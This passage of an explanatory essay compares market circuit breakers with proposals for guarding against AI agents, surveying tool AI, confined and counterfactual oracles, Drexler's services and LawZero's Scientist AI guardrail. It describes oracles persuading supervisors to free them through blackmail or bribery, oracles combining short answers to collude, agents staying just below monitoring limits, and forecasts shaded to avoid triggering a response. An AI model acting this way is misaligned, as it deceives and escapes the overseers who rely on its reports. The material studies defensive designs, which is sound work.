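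Suppose heavy selling pushes the lowest asking price for this share down to $23.75. The share then enters a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds. Buyers can still accept the offers at $23.75, but nobody can trade below that price. If buyers take those offers or the sellers withdraw them within that time, normal trading resumes. Otherwise, the exchange where the share is listed must declare a five-minute pause in trading the share on all exchanges.

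The band thus blocks bad trades immediately, and the more disruptive pause follows only if the problem persists. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states but only 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day. Pauses rose 22.5% from 2024, but the committee saw no need to adjust the bands. These counts do not show how many pauses were necessary.

Because the reference price follows the market, a share can still lose far more than 5% if it falls gradually. In 37 of the shares that Knight traded by mistake, the price moved by more than 10% over 45 minutes while Knight accounted for over half the trading. A move of that size spread evenly over that time would not have reached a 5% band. Bands slow the market down, but they cannot replace limits on the firm that sends the orders.

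The rules are changing because several exchanges plan to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week. On 5 August 2026 the SEC approved separate price bands for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The bands use two reference prices, the official closing price and the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is generally 20% below the lower of these, and the upper band 20% above the higher. A share that closed at $25 and last traded at $24 as of 7:45 p.m. could move between $19.20 and $30 overnight. The exchanges expect to begin on 6 December 2026.

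Software will immediately block extreme prices overnight, but reaching a price band will not automatically pause trading. The slower decision to halt a share is left to the listing exchange's discretion. After a halt, trading in the share cannot resume until the night session ends. The SEC reasoned that more buyers and sellers would be available by then.

### When the halts themselves cause harm

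On 24 August 2015, a worldwide fall in share prices triggered more trading halts than anyone had planned for. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the E-Mini had fallen by 5%, the most its rules allowed, before the stock market opened. Hundreds of securities hit their price bands after the opening.

The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that an SEC commissioner cited an estimate of more than 1,000 halts in exchange-traded funds, about 85% of the day's total. The figures agree if 1,278 was the total for all securities, since 85% of that is about 1,090. Either way, the day had roughly 30 times as many halts as an average day in 2025.

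Funds were especially vulnerable because their value depends on the shares they own. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of those shares by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When halts or delayed openings leave some shares without a current price, these firms cannot tell what the fund is worth and may stop trading it. The fund's price can then fall until it triggers a halt in the fund too. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings that morning, and The Trade reports that the SEC blamed trading rules and opening procedures for worsening the volatility.

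China had a worse experience with the market-wide breaker it introduced in January 2016. The breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The index fell through both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when the market closed after about 15 minutes of actual trading. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

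### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

Critics argued that the Chinese breaker had caused some of the selling it was meant to stop. Suppose the index has fallen by 6.5% and trading will end for the day at 7%. An investor who had planned to sell in the afternoon now has a reason to sell immediately, and potential buyers have a reason to wait. Both reactions push the index towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled it mathematically in 1994.

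The incentive depends on how long investors expect to be unable to trade, and on whether they can see the halt coming.

| Automatic halt | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| CME Stop Logic, 6 May 2010 | Chain of stop-loss orders would move the price too far | 5 seconds |
| US price bands in regular hours | Limit state lasts 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| US market-wide breaker, first level | S&P 500 falls 7% | 15 minutes |
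| Chinese breaker, first level | Index moves 5% | 15 minutes |
| Chinese breaker, second level | Index moves 7% | Rest of the day |

Hardly anyone would rush to sell to avoid a five-second pause, particularly one that depends on stop-loss orders other traders cannot see. The second Chinese threshold was public and close to the first, and the halt it triggered was much worse for anyone caught by it. After trading resumed on 7 January, the index fell from the first threshold to the second in only a couple of minutes, which is consistent with the magnet effect.

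But the market had other reasons to fall. The Chinese currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On 26 January, with no breaker in force, the main Shanghai index fell by more than 6%. The breaker may have accelerated the selling on 7 January, but the market could also fall sharply without it.

US experience gives the theory less support. The S&P 500 fell by 7% four times in March 2020, each time triggering the first level of the market-wide breaker, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020). It did not reach the second level, at 13%, on any of those days. Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* reports that the World Federation of Exchanges concluded from its own study that the March halts had relieved pressure on the market, though the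 federation's members operate such breakers and have an interest in defending them.

Price bands provide weaker evidence in the same direction. Only about 11% of limit states in 2025 led to a pause, and that share should have been higher if the threat of a pause regularly caused panic. However, a limit state begins only once the price has reached the band, so this figure cannot rule out a rush beforehand. A convincing test would compare equally severe falls with and without a halt nearby, but such pairs are rare. The Chinese case is still a good reason to space thresholds widely and keep the first halts short.

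### What made halts workable

A halt works only if traders cannot take their orders elsewhere. US shares trade on many exchanges, and in 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares while other venues carried on. The CFTC and SEC reported that some people thought the slowdown had sent orders to venues with fewer buyers and deepened the fall, while others thought it had attracted buyers. Price bands avoid this problem by applying to every venue that trades the share.

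Futures and shares still have separate limits overnight. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, describes periods when E-Mini futures had reached their limit but SPY, a fund that follows the same index, continued to trade. Optiver found that the E-Mini moved to the price implied by SPY every time the limit ended, so the limit had only hidden the fall.

Exchanges also have a clear danger signal. Each trade produces a price, which a computer can compare with a threshold without knowing who traded or why. A company trying to detect an intruder has no equivalent number, because an employee and a thief may open the same file in the same way. Limits like those in the Market Access Rule would suit some actions of AI agents that are easy to count, such as payments, file deletions or rented computing time. But a capable agent might learn the limit and stay just below it, whereas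 Knight's router was malfunctioning, not evading detection.

Finally, when a market pauses, investors keep their shares and money. They can withdraw their orders, and exchanges can cancel the worst trades afterwards. Exchanges can therefore tolerate dozens of pauses a day without first proving that each one is necessary. A company could pause an AI agent that drafts reports almost as freely. But if the agent controls a chemical plant, stopping it halfway through a process could be dangerous, so engineers would have to build a safe way to shut down before they could use an automatic halt.

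## Early proposals for AI that advises and does not act

Recognising an intruder takes more judgement than comparing a share price with a threshold, and a defence against a very capable agent may need a very capable AI. Between 2011 and 2019, several writers asked whether people could build such an AI that only gives advice. They worried mostly about the adviser turning on its owners, but their arguments are also relevant to whether an adviser could stop somebody else's agent.

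### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. One charity he reviewed was the Singularity Institute, which studied how to give a superhuman AI goals compatible with human ones. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, complained that the institute had neglected a safer option, which he called tool AI. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. His argument has four premises:

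- A program that chooses among actions calculates which one scores best, then does something with the result.
- Programmers can nearly always separate these steps. An agent carries out the best action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and some alternatives.
- A program that only calculates and displays is not trying to achieve anything through its display. It may be wrong, but it has no reason to mislead the user.
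- A highly intelligent program would probably work the same way, listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. Karnofsky was not highly confident of this.

He concluded that even a superhuman AI could run as a tool and would then be much safer than an agent whose designers had tried to get its goals right in advance.

Critics had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to act to gather data. He answered that it could work with the data it had and identify what other data would help. Its owners could also allow it a fixed set of harmless queries and extend its freedom as they gained experience. Others had said that people racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky replied that such people would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents, though he did not describe those measures.

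In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, had called for research on "tripwires", which were closer to a defence. These are automatic mechanisms, hidden from an AI, that shut it down if its behaviour departs from expected norms. A tripwire is a fixed-response tool that depends on secrecy. Tallinn admitted that nobody could yet say how useful tripwires would be.

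### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). His main objection was that displaying an answer is much harder than it sounds. Drivers can understand a suggested route, but a highly intelligent planner would often produce answers that nobody could check. The only justification for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue was a search tree of billions of possible sequences. If a planner produces a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, biologists may be unable to confirm even how the protein folds.

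The obvious remedy, making the program prefer answers that people understand, would lead it to select explanations for their effect on people's beliefs, which is a form of goal-directedness. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells the patient that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

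He also doubted that a planner could score every possible action, as Karnofsky had sketched, because hard problems have far too many. Anyone can count the moves in a given Rubik's Cube solution, but researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20. A general planner would have to invent its own search methods, and its recommendations would depend on those methods as well as on the scoring. Yudkowsky concluded that its builders would need much the same safety expertise as the builders of an agent.

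Finally, he disputed that giving advice is the natural way for software to work. Computers reallocate memory and trading programs place orders without consulting anyone, because human advice is usually not worth obtaining.

Yudkowsky's reply is convincing about tools that invent plans, but less so about a detector that only reports the probability that a command belongs to an attack. The problem returns if analysts want a reason for each alarm and developers train the detector on whether analysts accept that reason, because a persuasive false alarm would then score better than a poorly explained real one.

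### Confined oracles

Karnofsky distinguished tool AI, which is supposed to have no goals, from an oracle, which may have goals of its own but whose builders let it act only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined several ways to control an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

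The danger is that people act on the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest that an oracle could use blackmail, bribery or feigned benevolence to persuade its supervisors to release it. They mention informal experiments where people playing the oracle often succeeded. These experiments prove little about machines, so Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst. In their model, at least one possible answer would free the oracle, the oracle can find it, and escaping earns the highest possible reward. They propose two designs meant to be safe even under these assumptions.

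### The counterfactual oracle

A counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. A user asks about a measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer, which happens only occasionally. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.
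4. Without an erasure, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down. Only then does the user read the answer.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when the oracle reports its true expectation of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is one example. An answer that manipulates its reader earns nothing, because I is 0 whenever there is a reader. The oracle does best by reporting E(F | erasure), the value it expects F to have if nobody sees the answer.

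Everitt and colleagues (2019) reach the same conclusion from a causal diagram in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. In the diagram, the actual state of the world does not influence the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change the world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the public saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the public saw a forecast of 6. The network learned only from forecasts the public did not see. Its error on these fell to zero, but its published forecasts remained wrong because it did not account for their effect on profits.

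A warning should provide a forecast that ignores its own effect, though an investor would find this a serious flaw. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to be self-negating, meaning that the predictions lead people to prevent the predicted harm.

### An intrusion alarm that is scored only when nobody responds

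Suppose a program forecasts each hour whether an intruder will steal a company's files. In one hour, the chance of theft is 90% if nobody intervenes and 10% if the staff respond. The staff respond only to forecasts of 80% or more, because they have had too many false alarms. The table gives the expected squared error (lower is better).

| Forecast | Who reads it | Chance of theft | Expected squared error |
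|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Staff, who respond | 10% | 0.73 |
| 79% | Staff, who do nothing | 90% | 0.10 |
| 90% | Nobody | 90% | 0.09 |

If the company scores forecasts that its staff have read, the honest forecast scores badly because staff respond to it and usually prevent the theft. The best whole-number forecast is 79%, just low enough that nobody responds. Scoring only forecasts hidden from staff removes the incentive to understate the risk, and 90% becomes the best forecast.

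The drawback is that the alarm learns only from attacks that nobody responded to. Suppose intruders attempt a theft in 10 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the company hides 1% of forecasts, it can score about 88 a year, but these will include only one attempted theft every ten years on average. If it hides 10%, the alarm can learn from about one attempted theft a year, but the staff receive no warning in that hour. Hiding fewer forecasts for the most valuable machines would reduce the damage, but the alarm would then learn least about those machines.

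A second alarm cannot be used as a backup after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid putting the same question to another oracle then, because the first could predict that this would happen and factor the second's answer into its forecast. Defences that do not consult an oracle, such as a fixed limit on file transfers, could stay on, and the alarm would then forecast the thefts that get past them.

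The automatic scoring system also has to determine whether a theft took place, and the breaches that Farhang and Grossklags examined took months on average to discover. A system that closed each case after an hour would record most such thefts as no theft, and so train the alarm to ignore them.

Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. Dai (2019) explains in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the design amounts to ordinary machine learning that continues during use, with randomly chosen cases as training data. A company could instead train its alarm once on records of old attacks, which the alarm's forecasts cannot have influenced, but such records become outdated as attackers change their methods. In Holtman's variant, the erasures happen only in the model of the world that the oracle uses for planning, so the company doesn't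 have to leave alarms unanswered, but the forecasts are only as good as that model.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a list of answers that its builders consider safe. In the extreme case, the only possible answers are yes and no, and neither is likely to persuade anyone to release the oracle. People read every answer, so this oracle can still influence the outcome it predicts.

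It therefore suits questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. "Does this command belong to an attack?" is suitable because blocking the command does not change what it was, but "Will files be stolen in the next hour?" is not, because a warning may prevent the theft. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano describes labelling a random subset of cases, chosen after the system has made its decision. A company could block a suspicious command, have an analyst investigate a random sample of commands afterwards, and train the detector on the findings. This would take some of the analyst's time but would not require leaving any alarms unanswered.

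Short answers are safe only if oracles cannot combine them into a longer message. Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that any message of up to five bits is harmless. If two oracles each supply half of a ten-bit answer, they could together send a message that frees them both. A single oracle could do the same if it cares about its rewards over many questions. The builders must therefore settle the reward for each answer before asking the next question.

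A monitor that judges a million actions a day cannot meet that condition when investigating a single action may take days, so the design's guarantee does not cover it. The monitor could still be safe if it has no long-term goal to pursue through its answers, but its safety would then come from lacking that goal, which is Karnofsky's idea.

### Branwen's argument that tools lose to agents

All these designs assume that an AI that cannot act can be about as useful as an agent. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, disputes this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He makes claims about speed, intelligence and economics, any of which could be true without the others.

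He claims that requiring a person to approve and carry out each action slows everything down. By the time a broker has read one program's recommended trade, another program that trades by itself has already taken the offer.

The claim about intelligence is the stronger objection to Karnofsky's argument. Karnofsky assumed that tools and agents calculate equally well and differ only in what they do with the result. Branwen replies that calculating well requires many actions, such as choosing which data to learn from, which experiment to run, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. The methods that teach an AI to act in the world can also teach it to make these choices. A tool with fixed data and fixed computation spends as much effort on an easy question as on a hard one, and it cannot look up a missing fact that it needs for an answer. Taking away an AI's ability to act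 would therefore also make its predictions worse.

Branwen argues that agents will be worth more economically than tools because they act faster and think better. Even if every company preferred tools, each could gain an advantage by switching to agents, so voluntary restraint would be unstable.

Later events support the economic claim most clearly. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them. It also argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

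The evidence on intelligence is mixed. Language models gained most of their broad knowledge by predicting text that people had selected for them. That favours Karnofsky's claim that tool AI should be the default picture, one of the predictions that *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* examines. But developers have since improved these models by letting them search, run code and learn from the results, much as Branwen expected.

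### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) agrees that AI may become superintelligent but denies that this requires a single agent with broad goals. He expects a growing collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, that eventually covers nearly everything people want done. His main example is a translator, which might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology but whose task is to turn one text into another. Training it for both quality and efficiency would concentrate its computation on the translation.

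Drexler treats developing new services as a service in its own right, separate from using them, so that development systems build stable products and test them before release. This answers much of Branwen's claim about intelligence, because the development process can choose data and run experiments without the finished product doing either.

Drexler accepts that speed is often critical in tactical actions, but he considers quality more important in strategic planning. People could choose the strategy and still let software respond quickly within it. On competition, he argues that a system able to make excellent decisions could offer people excellent options instead, and that senior decision-makers will probably want to keep their authority.

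Drexler also addresses Yudkowsky's fear of manipulative advice. He argues that a developer can train an adviser to find plans that would work if the client adopted them, without rewarding it for getting them adopted. He concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

His case for defence is mainly about timing. Superintelligent services could exist before superintelligent agents, so people could use the services to prepare defences without opposition. Those defences could then constrain dangerous agents. He also thinks several advisers could check one another, because collusion between them would be easy to disrupt. In a company, for example, one service could search for software flaws, another could write repairs and a third could test them. This work would be finished before an attack, so it would not add to the response time.

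The Code Red and Slammer worms both spread even though patches already existed. Better services would produce repairs faster, but people might still not install them.

Some bounded services are also agentic. Drexler includes the development of stable, task-oriented agents among them, and a self-driving car chooses and carries out actions. He acknowledges that his model reduces the problem of controlling powerful agents but does not solve it, and that researchers still need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging. Four years later he judged that the model fitted developments in AI quite well, although he had not anticipated anything like language models.

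### Whether tools also lose in defence

Branwen compares tools and agents across all kinds of work. A defender's work is narrower, and tools can be fast enough for it. Karnofsky's tool AI, which recommends a response and waits for someone to read it, would be too slow against an intruder that finishes in minutes. But refusing an action is simple enough that a guardrail can do it inline, without anyone's approval. Such a guardrail is no longer purely advisory, because it acts in a limited way, but it still does not plan.

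The defender also has advantages that partly make up for lower intelligence. A company decides which machines an agent can reach, which actions need permission and what the logs record. It can set up decoy accounts that no honest user would open. Checking an action that the agent has already devised is usually easier than devising one. Yudkowsky's protein example shows that checking can also be impossible, and a company would then have to refuse whatever it could not verify and lose some useful work.

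Branwen's argument is much stronger when the defender does not know what to look for. Suppose an intruder controls one of 1,024 machines, and a test can show whether any machine in a chosen group is compromised. Halving the group after each result finds the machine in ten tests, while checking single machines in random order takes more than 500 on average. The choice of what to observe matters here, and a tool can make it because a programmer can write the halving procedure in advance. But if the intruder uses something that no test on the tool's list covers, such as a supplier's forgotten account that leaves no entries in the logs, the tool fails, and someone has to think of looking for such accounts.

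Karnofsky would let the tool propose the search and have a person approve it, but waiting for approval brings back the delay. Approving a set of read-only queries in advance would be faster. A system that chooses its own queries, however, is already a defending agent, even if it can do little worse than read confidential files. Following Drexler's separation of development from use, people or closely confined agents could do the open-ended search before an attack and turn the findings into fixed checks. The company would remain exposed to any weakness that an attacker found first.

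Competition also affects defence differently, because a company's guardrail does not need to outperform agents in the market. The company can require every agent on its systems to pass the check, just as the Market Access Rule requires brokers to check their orders. But checks cost money and delay work, so a company can gain an advantage by weakening them. Security firms promote defending agents for reasons close to Branwen's. Bengio and colleagues hope that their predictor, Scientist AI, can match agents in capability without becoming an agent.

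## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no goals

In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, worked with Cohen and other colleagues to propose Scientist AI, a predictor that could check AI agents without being an agent itself. That June he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. LawZero started with about $30 million, according to Weights & Biases' *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million more from Canada and Germany, part of which will pay for computing infrastructure in Canada.

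*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, June 2026, revised July 2026) describes the design in the most detail. It contains definitions, requirements and proofs but no experiments.

Their main concern is implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that a system's designers never specified. They trace it to two stages of ordinary training. A language model first learns to imitate text written by people, and may pick up their goals along with their language. Developers then reward the model for answers that people like, which favours answers that influence the reader. Scientist AI would use different training data to prevent the imitation and a different training signal to avoid rewarding influence.

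### How the system produces an answer

An ordinary language model learns to reproduce the sentence "The Earth is flat" if it occurs often enough. LawZero's training data would instead record that a named source made this claim on a certain date, which is true even though the claim is false. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act, and they call converting the training data in this way contextualization. Only direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven statements would appear as plain facts. Everything else, including published scientific theories, would be recorded as something somebody said.

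*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) considers what would happen if pages claiming that the Earth is flat flooded the internet. An ordinary model would become more likely to repeat the claim, while a model trained on contextualized data would mostly learn more about the people who make it.

The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement y and some context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad set of starting assumptions (the prior) and all the training data. Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it depends only on the prior, the data and the available computation, and not on the answer's effects, so an honest answer can still be wrong.

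A second component, the Explainer, generates hypotheses about hidden facts that might account for the Predictor's input. Suppose a guardrail is estimating the probability that a command will leak customer data, and the Predictor gives 3% from the command alone. The Explainer then generates the hypothesis that the account's password was stolen. The Predictor estimates a 20% probability that it was, a 60% chance of a leak if so, and a 1% chance otherwise. The new estimate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 1% = 12.8%. With many hypotheses, there are too many combinations to calculate them all. The system would instead draw a small number of combinations at random, according to the Predictor's probabilities, and average the results.

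The Explainer is also used in training. Outside mathematics and measurement, nearly all the data would be communication acts, so the Predictor might never learn to estimate whether the claims in them are true. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the Explainer to include "X is true" among its hypotheses whenever somebody has claimed X. Fornasiere and colleagues call this component the generator and do not require it to be trustworthy, because the Predictor evaluates everything it proposes.

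Finally, the scaffold decides whether to release an answer, withhold it or run further checks. Bengio and colleagues require this decision to follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

They list requirements for contextualization but do not provide an algorithm, and the sorting may be difficult in the cases that matter for security. For example, an intruder who controls a machine can write a false log entry stating that an employee logged in at 2 a.m. If the Predictor took that entry as fact because it looked like a direct measurement, it would reason from whatever the intruder wrote. It would be safer to record that the machine reported a login, so that the Predictor could consider tampering as an explanation.

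### Training without feedback from consequences

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of rewarding accurate forecasts through the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then deliberately plays badly. A predictor whose answers affect events could similarly help make its own forecasts come true if its training rewards forecasts that prove correct after people have acted on them.

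Consequence invariance is the rule that no training signal may depend on what the Predictor's answers cause. The rule excludes several common methods:

- Reinforcement learning that rewards a system for the effects of its outputs, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for producing answers that evaluators prefer.
- Objectives that optimise for expected future performance, as in model-based planning.
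- Choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by how well their forecasts turned out after deployment.
- Updating the Predictor during a training run on the results of its own answers.

The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, because this only requires a good model of the world. Developers may record the effects of its answers and add them to the data for a later training run. The counterfactual oracle also separates reward from influence, but unlike the Predictor, it requires some answers to be hidden from users.

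Under this rule, if the guardrail approves a command that turns out to be an attack, the company cannot correct the running Predictor by penalising it for the result. The company can instead describe the attack in the context of later queries, add a fixed rule to the scaffold or wait for the next training run. An agent that finds a new attack method may use it many times before that run.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule. If two possible futures share the same past and the prior gives them equal probability, swapping them must not change how training treats a Predictor. Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The probability of a step to the right equals the Predictor's released forecast, limited to between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling.

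A Predictor could exploit this to steer the marker to position 5, by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above. But left and right are equivalent here, so an invariant Predictor must satisfy

Q(right | position z) = 1 − Q(right | position −z)

The steering Predictor violates this condition because it gives 75% at both 3 and −3, and the two forecasts should add up to 100%. However, the condition allows a Predictor that steers the marker towards 0, which gives 25% at 3 and 75% at −3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also concede that observers would find it hard to verify the condition from the system's behaviour, and that a partly trained Predictor will probably not satisfy it exactly. For the latter reason, they impose the condition on the training process.

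The Predictor must also be stateless, meaning that each answer may depend only on the current query. This makes it harder for the Predictor to pursue a plan over many answers. But a guardrail needs to know what an agent did earlier to recognise an attack split into innocent-looking steps. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to include past queries in the context, which restores some of the memory that statelessness removes.

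### The log-odds guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer, and for the same probability if it withholds it. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, extend this to actions, such as installing a software patch that might interrupt an essential service. If p is the probability of harm when the action proceeds and b is the probability when it does not, the guardrail calculates

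excess log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(b / (1 − b))

A negative result counts as zero. The guardrail blocks the action if the result reaches a threshold, α.

Suppose the probability of harm is 2% if a command runs and 0.1% if it does not. The log-odds are about −3.9 and −6.9, so the excess is 3.0. This is above a threshold of 2, so the command is blocked. The table applies the same threshold to other cases.

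| Harm if blocked | Harm if allowed | Excess log-odds | Result at threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 3.0 | Blocked |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6 | Allowed |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 2.3 | Blocked |
| 10% | 40% | 1.8 | Allowed |

The measure is relative, so a threshold of 2 blocks any action that multiplies the odds of harm by about 7.4 or more, however low those odds were to begin with. This suits catastrophes, where even a tiny probability matters. But the threshold permits the action in the last row, which adds 30 percentage points of risk, because the situation was already dangerous. A network under attack is in that position, so a company would probably want a second limit on the absolute probability of harm.

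The formula also assumes that blocking is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues note that a system controlling other agents needs a cautious default for cases where doing nothing is also risky.

Many permitted actions can add up to a large risk. If 20 actions each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.2, none comes near the threshold, but together they raise the log-odds by 4 and the probability from 0.1% to about 5%. Bengio and colleagues suggest a risk budget for the whole deployment, from which each action would subtract its share, but they leave the details to future work. A budget of 2 would stop this sequence after ten actions.

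### The safety bound

Even with an honest target, training might produce a Predictor that misleads people, but Bengio and colleagues try to show that this is improbable. They choose a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside server, and set a limit on how much the system may raise the event's log-odds over the whole deployment. A Predictor counts as dangerous if it exceeds this limit even behind a guardrail that uses the Predictor's own risk estimates. Such a Predictor must underestimate the risk, since otherwise the guardrail would withhold its answers.

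The bound applies at every stage of training:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell and C_bad both depend on the Predictor's loss, the measure of how far its answers are from the target. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar losses. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when their settings are random. C_bad is a limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. This follows because the dangerous share of every band after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands is too.

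They expect R_shell to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 healthy users, sending each of them 100 critical messages. Its guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages in the same direction. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

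Bengio and colleagues present this figure as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But neural networks often make many errors for the same reason. A Predictor that had wrongly learned to treat friendly encouragement as harmless might misjudge all 10,000 messages. The share of Predictors with this flaw could then be closer to 1% than to 10^−20,000. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues concede that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if harmful errors coincide with the ways Predictors of similar accuracy commonly differ.

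They expect C_bad to be small because of consequence invariance. Training provides no signal about which Predictors would cause harm, so it could favour dangerous ones only by accident, if they shared some feature that happened to correlate with accuracy. This is a reasonable argument against deliberate selection, but it does not show how large an accidental effect could be.

Bengio and colleagues give no measured value for either term and state that neither can be computed directly in practice. Nearly all random networks are useless, so sampling them would reveal little about the rare accurate ones, which are what matter. If a large share of highly accurate predictors contained goal-seeking processes, R_shell would be large even though almost no random network contains one. The researchers propose training many Predictors from different starting points and searching for dangerous ones with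 similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

They also offer a weaker result that does not require C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the Bayesian posterior, so its guardrail should become as safe as one that uses the posterior. Someone would still have to show that the posterior-based guardrail is safe over a whole deployment.

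Neither result concerns how well the Predictor would stop another agent. For example, a Predictor that gives 50% for every statement counts as safe under the definition if people merely read its answers, because they learn nothing that could help them cause harm. But it is useless as a guard, because the excess log-odds are always zero and a guardrail with a threshold of 2 never blocks anything.

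### Hidden goals, self-fulfilling forecasts and unexpressed knowledge

Critics could argue that a network trained only to predict may still develop an internal process that pursues a goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would be dangerous only if it made the guardrail underestimate harm repeatedly and in a coordinated way. Such patterns should be rare, and training does nothing to encourage them. The reply therefore depends entirely on both terms of the bound being small.

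Self-fulfilling forecasts raise a different problem. Suppose customers will withdraw their money from a bank if the published forecast of its failure is above 50%. The bank then has a 90% chance of failing, compared with 5% otherwise. Forecasts of 90% and 5% would both be correct once published, so an accurate Predictor could pick either, and its choice would greatly change the bank's chance of failing.

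Bengio and colleagues respond by treating the release of a forecast as an action. The Predictor has to answer questions of the form "What is the probability of failure if the system publishes 90%?", and training may not adjust it according to what publication causes. The scaffold then looks for a forecast q that remains correct when published:

q = Q(y | x, the system publishes q)

If there are several, the scaffold chooses by an explicit rule, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm (5% here). The choice still steers events, but people can read the rule. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

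Sometimes no forecast remains correct once it is published. With the intrusion alarm from the previous section, a forecast of 90% makes staff respond, which cuts the chance of theft to 10%, while a forecast of 10% leaves it at 90%. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold can then publish the forecast closest to the probability that results from publishing it. Among whole percentages this is 79%, which is just low enough that nobody responds. Ordinary scoring produced the same evasive answer. The company would do better to ask for the probability of theft if the staff do not respond, which is 90% regardless of who hears the forecast.

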